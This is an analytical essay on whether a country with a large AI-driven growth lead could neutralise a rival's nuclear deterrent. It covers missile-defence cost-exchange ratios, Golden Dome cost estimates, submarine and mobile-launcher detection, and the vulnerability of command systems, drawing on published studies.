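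In past crises where one side was at least a hundred times richer than the other, the poorer side was a small state such as North Korea. A hundredfold gap between the United States and China would be different because China has a large industrial base, long-range missiles and submarines, and does not need a protector. Such a gap could also change how effective each side's weapons are against the other's. No state has yet used its wealth to eliminate an opponent's second strike, so the richer side in every crisis in these datasets had to accept whatever second-strike capability its opponent had.

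## Cost studies of missile defence

A leader could try to avoid retaliation by shooting down the laggard's missiles. Since the 1960s, the main economic argument against this has been the cost-exchange ratio. If stopping a $1 million missile costs $10 million, the ratio is ten to one against the defence.

In the longer of two essays on AI and nuclear weapons, Pimpale recounts how the problem arose. American engineers began work on their first serious system, Nike Zeus, when planners expected to face a few dozen Soviet missiles, but by the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the Soviets could offset a nationwide defence for less than it would cost the United States to build. In 1967 the Johnson administration settled for a thinner system, aimed mainly at China's small force. Its last remnant, which protected missile silos in North Dakota,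 became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to close it the same year.

President Reagan revived the idea in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Two years later Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, said any new defence had to survive an attack on itself and be cheaper at the margin than the missiles that would defeat it. "At the margin" means comparing the cost of one more missile with the cost of stopping it, ignoring what both sides have already spent. If the missile is cheaper, the other side can answer any addition to the defence by building more missiles. Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025) repeats a claim that the Soviet Union had found a way to overwhelm Star Wars for 5 per cent of its cost. The programme ended in 1993 without deploying a defence.

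### What a richer side can afford

Nitze's test suits rivals with similar budgets. A much richer country can fail it and still keep up, provided that

$$\frac{\text{leader's budget}}{\text{laggard's budget}} > \text{cost-exchange ratio}$$

Suppose stopping a missile costs ten times as much as adding one, and the laggard spends $1 billion a year on 1,000 new missiles. The leader needs $10 billion a year to stop them all. If it spends five times as much as the laggard, it can stop only 500 of each year's missiles, so the number it can't stop grows by 500 a year. If it spends fifty times as much, it can stop all 1,000 and have $40 billion a year left over.

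The budgets here are what each side spends on this contest, and a frightened laggard may spend a much larger share of its output on it than the leader does. If the leader has ten times the laggard's output but spends 1 per cent of it on defences, while the laggard spends 5 per cent of its own on missiles, the leader's budget is only twice the laggard's.

Fast growth can eventually overcome even a cost ratio that heavily favours offence over defence. If the two budgets start out equal and grow at 30 and 3 per cent a year, the leader's is ten times the laggard's after about ten years, a hundred times after twenty and a thousand times after thirty. A ratio of a thousand to one would protect the laggard for only about twenty years longer than a ratio of ten to one, unless the laggard found a cheaper way to get its warheads through.

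### Could AI reverse the ratio?

AI might also change the cost ratio. In the example from Pimpale's shorter article, cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000 makes the ratio ten to one in the defence's favour, so the leader no longer needs the larger budget.

Pimpale argues that aerospace products are expensive mainly because of the office work behind them. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales, legal and administrative work for another 21 to 22 per cent. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Extra paperwork and staff with security clearances add to the cost of military products. Pimpale cites an index of exposure to AI that ranks aerospace manufacturing above about 70 per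 cent of industries, level with real estate.

This evidence supports a smaller fall in cost than the example needs. The article forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, but going from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million and make the cost ratio even. The company accounts support less than a tenfold cut. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost, total costs would fall by about half at one company and about two thirds at the other. To reach a tenfold cut, the cost of building and launching the rockets would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. The exposure index measures how much of an industry's work resembles what AI can do, but not how the industry's prices would change.

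Savings on design also matter less in a large production run. A small rocket company has to recover its engineers' salaries from a handful of launches, while a country building 10,000 interceptors can spread them over all 10,000, so free engineering would take little off the price of each one. The star tracker is expensive largely because companies make so few of them, and mass production would lower its price without AI.

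Pimpale's forecast does not depend on better robots. A country with a full growth lead would have them, and they could cut the production costs that office automation would not reduce. But the laggard's missiles would probably get cheaper too, because making them takes the same kind of work. If AI made interceptors ten times cheaper and the laggard's less capable AI made missiles three times cheaper, the ratio of defence costs to attack costs would only fall from ten to one to about three to one.

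### Warheads and balloons

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes during the boost phase. Its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase and falls through the atmosphere in under a minute. These figures come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), in which physicists and engineers assessed whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten, at any time in the next 15 years. They did not assess the harder problem of defending against Russian and Chinese missiles.

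The only system that now defends the continental United States against such missiles works in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California, each of which releases a small "kill vehicle" to collide with the warhead. Since 1999 it has hit the target in 11 of 20 tests, and the tests were fairly easy. In every successful test, the organisers chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. They have never tested the system against several missiles at once.

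If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead and the shots fail independently, firing four gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. But the extra shots don't help if all four interceptors share a design fault or head for the wrong object. The physicists expect the crews to fire four or five interceptors at every object that might be a warhead, which would use up all 44 after about ten objects.

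An attacker can easily supply more than ten objects. With no air in space to slow it down, a foil balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release dozens of balloons and hide the warhead inside another so that they all look alike. A 2012 review by the National Academies, quoted in the physicists' study, concluded that any practical defence must be able to pick out the warhead in space. North Korea could also set off a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 kilometres would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the main tracking radars could not follow objects in or behind it.

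Decoys can determine whether defence costs less than attack. In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that AI could cut the price of a midcourse interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. That excludes the silo, which now costs about $21 million and takes mostly manual labour to build. The physicists put the price of one more long-range missile at about $20 million. Four $3 million shots at a single warhead would cost $12 million, less than the missile. If the missile also carried nine convincing balloon decoys, which would cost the laggard almost nothing, shooting four times at each of the ten objects would cost $120 million.

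Pimpale suggests two remedies. One interceptor could carry tens of kill vehicles, and a laser pulse could boil a little material off the surface of each object, which would push a balloon off course but barely move a warhead. Both are plausible uses of AI-assisted engineering. The lagging country could respond with heavier decoys, though each would take up weight that might otherwise go to another warhead.

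### Interceptors in orbit

Decoys are much less of a problem if the defence hits the missile while its engines are still burning, but an interceptor has to be very close to do that. Russia and China are too large for interceptors stationed around their borders to reach missiles from most launch sites in time, so the interceptors would have to be in space.

Interceptors in low orbit can't stay above a launch site, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to reach a missile launched from it. The table gives the American Physical Society's estimates of how many would need to be in orbit to keep enough within reach of a North Korean launch.

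| Missiles launched together | If interceptors fire automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

According to one study, stopping a single solid-fuel Hwasong-18 from North Korea would take 1,600 interceptors in space if they fire without waiting for approval. Writers often cite this figure for one North Korean missile, but it is easy to confuse with the study's estimate for four of the older liquid-fuel missiles, which is also 1,600 and is the case shown in its illustration. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that every interceptor works and do not include defending Alaska, the northern Midwest or the northern parts of either coast.

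Stopping a Hwasong-18 takes four times as many interceptors as stopping a Hwasong-15 because the Hwasong-18 burns out sooner. An interceptor would have about 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only about 120 to reach a Hwasong-18. Allowing for the time it takes to accelerate, it could travel roughly half as far against the Hwasong-18 and therefore cover a quarter of the area. A laggard could shorten the time further. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base would need to burn for only 150 seconds to reach Seattle, and that designers could make the burn shorter.

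Giving an officer 30 seconds to confirm an attack by one Hwasong-18 would more than double the size of the constellation needed. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support an American space defence and argue that it must make decisions at machine speed. They quote its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, as saying that people can control every decision in peacetime but that automation would increase as a threat accelerated. Letting good AI make these decisions would save the leading country a great deal of money, but the software might mistake a space launch for an attack.

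The physicists calculate from these constellation sizes that adding a $20 million missile to a salvo would force the defence to spend about 1,000 times as much. They think the ratio would still be highly unfavourable for the defence if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

### The price of Golden Dome

The United States is now trying to build such a system. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including interceptors in space, and soon named it Golden Dome. He said it would cost $175 billion, take about three years and be "very close to 100 percent" effective (Harrison 2025, *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*). The official cost estimate has since risen to $185 billion.

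The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the cost of such a system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration has not published its design, so the office priced its own four-layer design that would meet the requirements in Trump's order. The top layer would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes two lower layers, one with 60 long-range interceptors at each of three sites and the other with 48 smaller interceptors at each of four sites. The fourth layer would protect individual regions.

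The orbiting layer accounts for $743 billion of the total, according to extracts in The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each interceptor costs $22 million and lasts about five years before atmospheric drag brings it down, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years means building about 30,000. Cheaper rockets would save little, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total.

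The budget office's earlier, lower figure of up to $542 billion covered a system that could stop only "one or two" North Korean missiles, as Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Golden Dome Fact Sheet* (2026) points out. The widely cited figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years probably comes from Harrison's 2025 report for the American Enterprise Institute. A passage reproduced by the Association of Air Force Missileers puts the cost of the most ambitious version, the "Robust All-Threat Defense", at $3.6 trillion in 2026 dollars, or $4.4 trillion with future inflation. Harrison designed this version to try to match what Trump had promised, though it would still not stop everything.

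The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* quotes Guetlein's reply to the outside estimates: "they're not estimating what I'm building". That may well be true, but a much cheaper system would probably also do much less. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a goal well short of stopping a full Russian attack. The budget office thinks Russia or China could overwhelm even its $1.2 trillion design with the missiles they already have.

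Lamb and Grego, the physicists who led the American Physical Society study, go further in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). For a country with a growth lead, the financial objection is weaker than the technological one. Harrison's $3.6 trillion is $180 billion a year, about 0.6 per cent of current American output. After a decade of growth at 30 per cent a year, the same annual sum would be about 0.04 per cent.

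Pimpale's estimate for the orbiting layer is far lower, at about $20 billion for 100,000 interceptors, or $200,000 each. Half of that is for launch, at a hoped-for $100 per kilogram, and half is for manufacturing. The manufacturing figure starts from a 1988 official estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American project, which works out at about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. Pimpale then guesses that mass production and AI would lower this to $100,000. The budget office's price for an interceptor in orbit is about 110 times Pimpale's.

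The satellite industry can already build and launch satellites at a price between these two. SpaceX planned its Starlink internet satellites at about $3 million per tonne, including launch. At that rate, an interceptor and its housing, which the physicists expect to weigh about 0.6 tonnes together, would cost $1.8 million. The next table applies all three prices to one additional solid-fuel missile costing $20 million, assuming 1,600 interceptors per missile. The last column assumes that the two sides' budgets start equal and grow at 30 and 3 per cent a year.

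| Price of an interceptor in orbit | Cost of stopping one more missile | Cost-exchange ratio | Years until the leader can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 million (Congressional Budget Office) | $35 billion | 1,760 to 1 | 32 |
| $1.8 million (Starlink's cost per tonne) | $2.9 billion | 144 to 1 | 21 |
| $200,000 (Pimpale) | $320 million | 16 to 1 | 12 |

Even at Pimpale's price, defence would cost more than offence. For the defence to break even, an interceptor could cost no more than $12,500 in orbit, but launch alone would cost $60,000 (0.6 tonnes at $100 per kilogram). The table also understates the relative cost of defence, because interceptors need replacing every five years, while a missile in a silo can last for decades. A leader relying on space interceptors would therefore have to spend many times more than the laggard, however advanced its factories were.

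The leader's position improves if it attacks first. If it destroys nine of every ten missiles on the ground, the laggard has to build ten to launch one, and Pimpale's ratio falls from 16 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, before counting the cost of the attack. Pimpale has in mind a defence used after such an attack, and calls a defence against an intact arsenal implausible. Pimpale's main doubt about stopping the surviving missiles is whether a country could mass-produce hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors, since factory workers have never written down much of the know-how involved.

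### Stopping every warhead

A leader with unlimited money would still need a defence that hardly ever failed. If a defence stops each warhead with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of stopping all *N* of them is

$$p^N$$

If a defence has a probability *p* = 0.99 of stopping each of 500 warheads, about five get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is under 1 per cent. For an even chance of stopping them all, *p* has to be about 0.9986 (0.5 to the power of 1/500).

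| Warheads launched | Average number getting through at 99% | Chance of stopping all at 99% | Success rate needed for an even chance of stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06 | 94% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 98.6% |
| 500 | 5 | 0.7% | 99.86% |
| 1,500 | 15 | Less than one in a million | 99.95% |

No real defence has come close to these rates. The American Physical Society study cites an estimate that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the medium-range missiles in one Iranian attack in 2024. If a defence stopped 80 per cent of 500 warheads, 100 would arrive. Long-range warheads also travel more than twice as fast as those missiles did.

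Adding layers brings the target closer, but by less when the layers fail together, as they often do. Three layers that each stop 89 per cent of what reaches them would together stop about 99.87 per cent if they failed independently. But a single radar network may guide two of them, and a hit in the boost phase can leave the warhead tumbling through a cloud of debris, which makes interception harder for the midcourse layer. If there is a 5 per cent chance that one software fault disables the whole defence, its chance of stopping every warhead is at most 95 per cent, however good the interceptors are. As with a disarming strike, the leader could not rule out such a fault by testing.

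For a government that only wants to limit damage, stopping 495 of 500 warheads would be a major success, though the other five could destroy five cities.

### Missiles already built

Nitze's test compares the cost of one more missile with the cost of one more interceptor, but the leader also has to defend against the missiles the laggard already owns. According to a 2025 US intelligence estimate summarised in SOFX's *Defense Intelligence Agency Releases Missile Threat Assessment to U.S. Homeland*, Russia has about 350 land-based long-range missiles and can load 192 more onto submarines. China has about 400 on land and may have 700 by 2035.

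Replacing Russia's 350 land-based missiles would cost $7 billion, at $20 million each. Countering them from space would cost about $12 trillion at the budget office's price for an interceptor, or about $110 billion at Pimpale's. Both estimates for the defence are probably too high, because Russia's bases are far apart and an interceptor out of reach of one may be within reach of another. Even so, the leader must spend most of that money before its defence is much use, while the laggard can wait to see whether the system works before paying for anything new.

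According to the American Physical Society study, a system of space interceptors would take a decade or more to design and build, and about as long again to expand significantly. Defense Daily's *The Golden Dome* reports plans for a first test of Golden Dome in 2028 and about a decade to field a system. AI should shorten the design work more than the flight tests, and no country could hide thousands of satellites while launching them. A laggard that feared the finished constellation could shoot at the first few hundred satellites, while there were too few to protect themselves or anything else.

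Democracies may also find it hard to keep funding a defence through years when it offers little protection. The 2027 budget sought about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, but only $398 million of that was in the ordinary defence request (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The rest depended on a separate spending bill. In August 2026 the head of the programme warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made it a priority (Novelly, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). A former Pentagon official doubts that it will outlast Trump's presidency, partly because it is so closely associated with him (Waterman, *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*). A country growing at 30 per cent a year would have fewer arguments about how to fund a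 defence, but it might have just as many about whether building one was wise.

### Delivery without ballistic missiles

The laggard could send its warheads around the defences that the leader has paid for. It could fire cruise missiles, which fly low and stay inside the atmosphere, or short-range missiles from ships near the coast. Russia has developed both the Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, to get around American defences. A state could also hide a bomb in a shipping container or a warehouse.

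Each way of delivering a nuclear weapon needs its own defence. The Congressional Budget Office's *National Cruise Missile Defense* found that existing technology could stop cruise missiles, but that protecting the 48 contiguous states would cost at least about $75 billion. That is far less than Golden Dome would cost. Pimpale is not very worried about the Poseidon torpedo either, because it can attack only coastal targets, and the leading country could place sonar near its main ports and sink the torpedo as it approached.

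A hidden bomb is much harder to defend against. More than ten million containers reach American seaports every year, and the bomb could go off before anyone opened the container holding it. Smuggling it in would cost the laggard little beyond the warhead, so no plausible fall in the price of interceptors would restore the defence's advantage. But the laggard would run serious risks. It would have to trust a small team with a nuclear weapon on foreign soil, possibly for years, and it might lose contact with them in a war. If the leader found the bomb, it might treat its presence as an attack.

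A laggard with a few hundred missiles it could rely on would have little reason to risk smuggling warheads into the leader's cities. If it expected the leader's missile shield to stop those missiles, however, it might decide that it had no better option, and it would need only a few warheads. Even an excellent shield could therefore leave the leader unsure whether two or three warheads were hidden in its cities.

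## Technical studies of whether nuclear forces can be found or disabled

A leader would also look for ways to find and destroy the laggard's weapons before launch, or to block the order to fire them, so that its missile shield had far fewer missiles to intercept. Missiles in silos are the easiest to find, and warheads are now much more accurate. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2017 that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 80 per cent.

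Lieber and Press also modelled how well satellites and drones could watch North Korea's roads. The results supported their view that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy, and they advised states to keep several kinds of nuclear forces in case one failed. In an earlier model from 2006, they found that a surprise American attack could plausibly destroy Russia's whole long-range nuclear arsenal. Pimpale points out that the 2006 model made several optimistic assumptions, and that Russia's defences were in much worse condition then than now.

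The best historical support for their view comes from Austin Long and Brendan Green, who in 2015 used declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct how American intelligence tracked Soviet forces. They concluded that the United States could often locate Soviet missile submarines and had made real progress against mobile missiles on land, at a time when most scholars thought both were safe. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The Soviet Union learned how easily the Americans could hear its submarines partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who sold it secrets from 1967 to 1985. A country behind in AI-driven growth could be just as vulnerable for years without knowing it.

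### Submarines

During the Cold War, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines mostly because they were noisy. A quiet American attack submarine could wait near a Soviet port and follow one throughout its patrol. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. Both now build quieter submarines, and the United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Modern submarines are so hard to hear that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

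American missile submarines disperse across tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Russia and China keep theirs in *bastions*, areas near home that they can guard with aircraft, ships, mines and seabed sensors. Stefanick estimates that each country's bastions cover about 3 million square kilometres in total.

An attacker that has not followed a submarine from port has to search for it. Because the submarine may move into water that the attacker has already checked, the chance of finding it after a time *t* is roughly

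$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. One full sweep gives a chance of about 63 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes three times as long.

Stefanick applies this to ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in one country's bastions. The calculation favours the attacker by assuming that it knows which part of the bastion each missile submarine is in, detects everything within 10 kilometres, has no false alarms and meets no interference. Even so, a full sweep takes 63 days, and the chance of finding all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after 180. The next table extends the calculation to the larger fleets that a country with a growth lead might buy.

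| Attack submarines searching | Chance of finding all five within a day | Within a week | Within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Almost none | Almost none | About 10% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 14% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 32% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 4,000 | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At roughly $4 billion each, 4,000 attack submarines would cost $16 trillion, or about half of American output today. After a decade of growth at 30 per cent a year, that would be about 4 per cent of one year's output, so the country could afford the search, at least in theory. But 4,000 submarines in 3 million square kilometres would be only about 27 kilometres apart, and any country would notice a fleet like that in its home waters. The attack submarines would also have to keep tracking each missile submarine they found while they looked for the others.

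The defender is also searching for the intruders. If its sensors find intruders at three times the rate that intruders find its missile submarines, the defender will make the first detection three times out of four. A missile submarine whose crew suspects it is being followed can lead the follower past friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called "delousing". Other countermeasures are cheap. Stefanick mentions decoys that play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and mines that can be switched on from shore. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, passes on a suggestion that a country worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

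Buying more sensors also creates more false alarms. Suppose 100,000 underwater sensors each test for the faint sound of a submarine 10,000 times an hour, and background noise triggers a false alarm in one test in a million. The network then produces 1,000 false alarms an hour, in an ocean with perhaps a dozen real targets. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Stefanick reports a theoretical result that tracking software can lose its targets once false alarms become too dense, even with unlimited computing power. A network that also measured heat and magnetism would do better than one that only listened, because readings from one kind of sensor can be checked against readings from another.

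Stefanick estimates that following American submarines with underwater drones would take about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 kilometres apart across 10 million square kilometres so that another could always take over when one ran low on power. Stefanick calls this impractical. If each drone cost $10 million, they would cost $1 trillion in total, which is too much for any navy today but not for a country with a large growth lead. Noise would be a harder problem to solve with money, because a signal strong enough to reach the next drone would probably also reach the submarine.

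Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, agrees after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI that analyses sounds from listening devices improved detection, and only gradually. Warming seas may also be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models how sound travels through the water and finds that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

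Other analysts are less confident. The Hoover Institution thinks drones and new sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to stalk submarines, but that the technical hurdles are large. Pimpale finds no single technology that would make the oceans transparent, but thinks a combination might within two to four years if AI sped up design and production enough. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about two sides with similar technology, but objects that AI could give one side a lead of many years.

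Stefanick's forecast of 20 safe years for submarines depends on the pace of research. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. On its first patrol, the last Columbia-class submarine would then face technology 50 years more advanced than its planners expected it to face by retirement. This is a thought experiment, and faster research can't reduce the background noise in the sea. Still, it is a good reason not to apply Stefanick's forecast to a world in which one country has a large growth lead.

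### Mobile launchers

A mobile launcher survives by moving away before the attacker's missile lands. If it drives unobserved at 50 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes, it could be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of its last known position, an area of roughly 870 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is about 7,900 square kilometres, nine times as large. Even a short gap in sensor coverage therefore helps the defender.

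MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies made tracking look far too easy because they implicitly assumed that the defender would operate its launchers badly. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a grant proposal, similarly argues that surveillance gaps of tens of minutes, which other researchers had played down, would repeatedly let launchers move tens of kilometres undetected. In the foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, the defender moves its launchers mainly during such gaps, so the attacker grows steadily less certain where they are.

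More satellites would shorten the gaps, and radar satellites can see at night and through cloud. A radar constellation able to track launchers would probably need at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, which a growth lead would make easy to afford. The system would still have to distinguish a launcher from an ordinary truck every time the two passed under the same bridge. If its software had a 99 per cent chance of following the right vehicle through each hour, it would have a 79 per cent chance of still following it after a day. With 100 launchers on the road, it would have a 37 per cent chance of following all of them correctly for one hour.

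Tunnels, forests and dummy trucks make the attacker's job harder, and all cost far less than a satellite constellation. An attacker with poor information can compensate by using more warheads to hit every place a launcher might have reached. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a planned American radar system could follow China's DF-31 missiles continuously, but thought the missiles might still not survive because the American arsenal was so large.

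*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) reaches the opposite conclusion from MacDonald. It predicts that AI, drones, cloud computing and faster missiles will make mobile weapons increasingly vulnerable. It also says American officials had underestimated the speed of technological change for over a decade.

Wartime attempts to destroy mobile missile launchers have had mixed results. In 1991 American and allied aircraft spent weeks looking for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. In June 2025 Israel destroyed about half of Iran's launchers in twelve days, by its own military's count. Israeli aircraft and drones met little opposition over Iran, an advantage no attacker could count on over Russia or China. Launcher hunting has improved since 1991, but conventional raids that last for days are a poor guide to an attack that has to succeed within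 minutes.

Mobile launchers are also hard to find only when they are out on the road. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons in peacetime, at known locations that a surprise attack could target. A laggard could fix much of this problem without new technology by sending more launchers out on patrol, but that would put more nuclear weapons on its roads and increase the risk of an accident.

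### Can a computer see through deception?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, doubts that AI could locate an adversary's nuclear forces well enough for a splendid first strike, even with excellent sensors. According to Fearon's summary of Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, results in theoretical computer science imply that no computer, perhaps not even a quantum one, could do the necessary *sensor fusion*, which means combining reports from many sensors into one picture of what is where. Geist adds that the defender can make this task as hard as it likes by adding decoys.

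To see why the task grows so quickly, suppose a satellite photographs ten identical trucks and photographs them again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks between the two pictures. With 20 trucks, there are more than two billion billion. Ordinary software can still match two pictures quickly because it does not need to check every combination. But no known fast method always finds the best match across three or more pictures.

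This limit may protect the laggard less than it seems to. Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, and trucks 100 kilometres apart are easy to distinguish. An attacker may also be satisfied with a good answer instead of the best one, especially if it only wants to limit damage. A clever defender would try to create hard cases by bunching its trucks together and mixing in decoys, but it could not be sure that it had created enough of them.

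Geist's case is stronger where information is missing. If one real launcher and nine decoys look identical to every sensor, no amount of intelligence can pick out the real one with better than one-in-ten odds. The attacker then has to hit all ten, so the outcome again depends on relative costs, this time of a decoy and a warhead. A leader with fifty times the laggard's budget might win that contest too.

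### What money cannot buy

A rich enough country could buy most of the equipment that these studies discuss. Pimpale's case for a workable first strike depends on this. The satellites, sensors and interceptors needed for such a strike are physically possible and use known technologies, but they are now too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers.

Fearon objects that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Money does not remove this objection. If an attack needs 1,000 separate steps to go right, each must work about 99.93 per cent of the time for the attack to have an even chance of success. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one step is that reliable takes roughly 4,300 trials without a failure. A leading country with cheap factories could afford millions of such trials and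 add backups for the steps most likely to fail. But it couldn't rehearse the whole attack against an enemy trying to defeat it, and a fault that appeared only in those conditions could ruin many steps at once.

The leading country also could not be certain that it had found every weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis, American aircraft photographed the island repeatedly, but Washington learned only in 1992 that nearly 100 smaller nuclear warheads had also been there. Suppose the leading country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the laggard has a hidden reserve, and that a search would find such a reserve nine times in ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But if any reserve would be somewhere the sensors can't see, finding nothing is not evidence, and the chance remains 20 per cent.

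The search doesn't have to find every weapon if, as Pimpale proposes, missile defences intercept the few that survive. But those defences would be another large system that the leading country had never used in a nuclear war.

This uncertainty protects the laggard only if it makes the leader cautious. A government that trusted its AI advisers too much, or thought war was coming anyway, might attack based on simulations that were wrong.

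The reassuring studies also assume that both rivals can keep up economically. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser 2025), which introduces the set of articles that includes Stefanick's, finds that American prospects for limiting damage are "poor and declining". *Variable MADness* quotes Glaser as expecting MAD to last because the contest is between "economically and technically capable superpowers", so modest spending on retaliation offsets heavy spending on attack. A large growth lead would leave only one rival fitting that description. The laggard might still be able to afford decoys and tunnels, but it would have to know which ones the leader's newest sensors could see through.

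### Command systems

AI systems became much better at breaking into computer networks during 2026, so the threat to nuclear command systems may be changing faster than the threat to submarines. Pimpale thinks AI helps an attacker most directly against command systems, because attacking them is nearly all software work and intelligence gathering. Much of the software in these systems is old and almost certainly has flaws.

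Goldstein and Salib think nuclear arsenals may resist AI well because they are primitive. The first bombs contained no computers, modern missiles could run on technology familiar in the 1950s, and the weapons are not on a network that a hacker could enter. Until 2019, part of the American command system stored data on eight-inch floppy disks.

Malware can still reach computers that are isolated from the internet, as Stuxnet did when it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian plant around 2010. But isolation makes hacking harder, because hackers, whether human or AI, usually succeed by trying many things and watching what happens, and an isolated network gives them little feedback. If the defender notices one attempt, it can repair the flaw and go on alert. Stuxnet also did its damage over months, whereas an attack on nuclear command would have to work everywhere at a chosen moment.

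The defender can use AI to search its own software for flaws, although a lagging country's AI would miss some that the leader's could find. It can also avoid relying on software for some tasks. Fearon suggests stricter isolation and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. These methods are slower than modern electronics, but they give a hacker very little to attack.

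Fearon notes that a hack would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or the overthrow of the target's government. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so even a short delay could stop a state from launching its silo missiles on warning of an attack. A short delay would help the attacker much less against submarines that took weeks to find. A state that relies on launching on warning therefore has more to fear from AI hacking than one that relies on submarines.

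Hackers cannot remotely alter Britain's letters of last resort, which are sealed and addressed to its submarine commanders, because the letters are handwritten and kept in safes on board. But a letter may tell the commander not to retaliate, and it is useless if the attacker has already found the submarine.

According to Pimpale, if officers in a bunker cannot reach the leadership, Russia's Perimeter system gives them the authority to decide whether to launch, rather than launching automatically like the doomsday machine often described in popular accounts. A retired Soviet general said that planners had considered a fully automatic version but rejected it because it could start a war by accident. To launch, the officers would still need surviving missiles and a way to send them orders.

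### The dangers of making retaliation certain

A lagging country that feared for its command system could go much further than Britain or Russia has. Goldstein and Salib consider what the United States might do if it fell behind. As far as the public knows, only the president can order a nuclear launch, so an assassination could interrupt the chain of command. Washington could respond by giving more people the authority to launch. States could also build true "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone sends a coded message at regular intervals. In the most extreme version, a weak state would threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not prevent this, because the weapons would not need to be launched.

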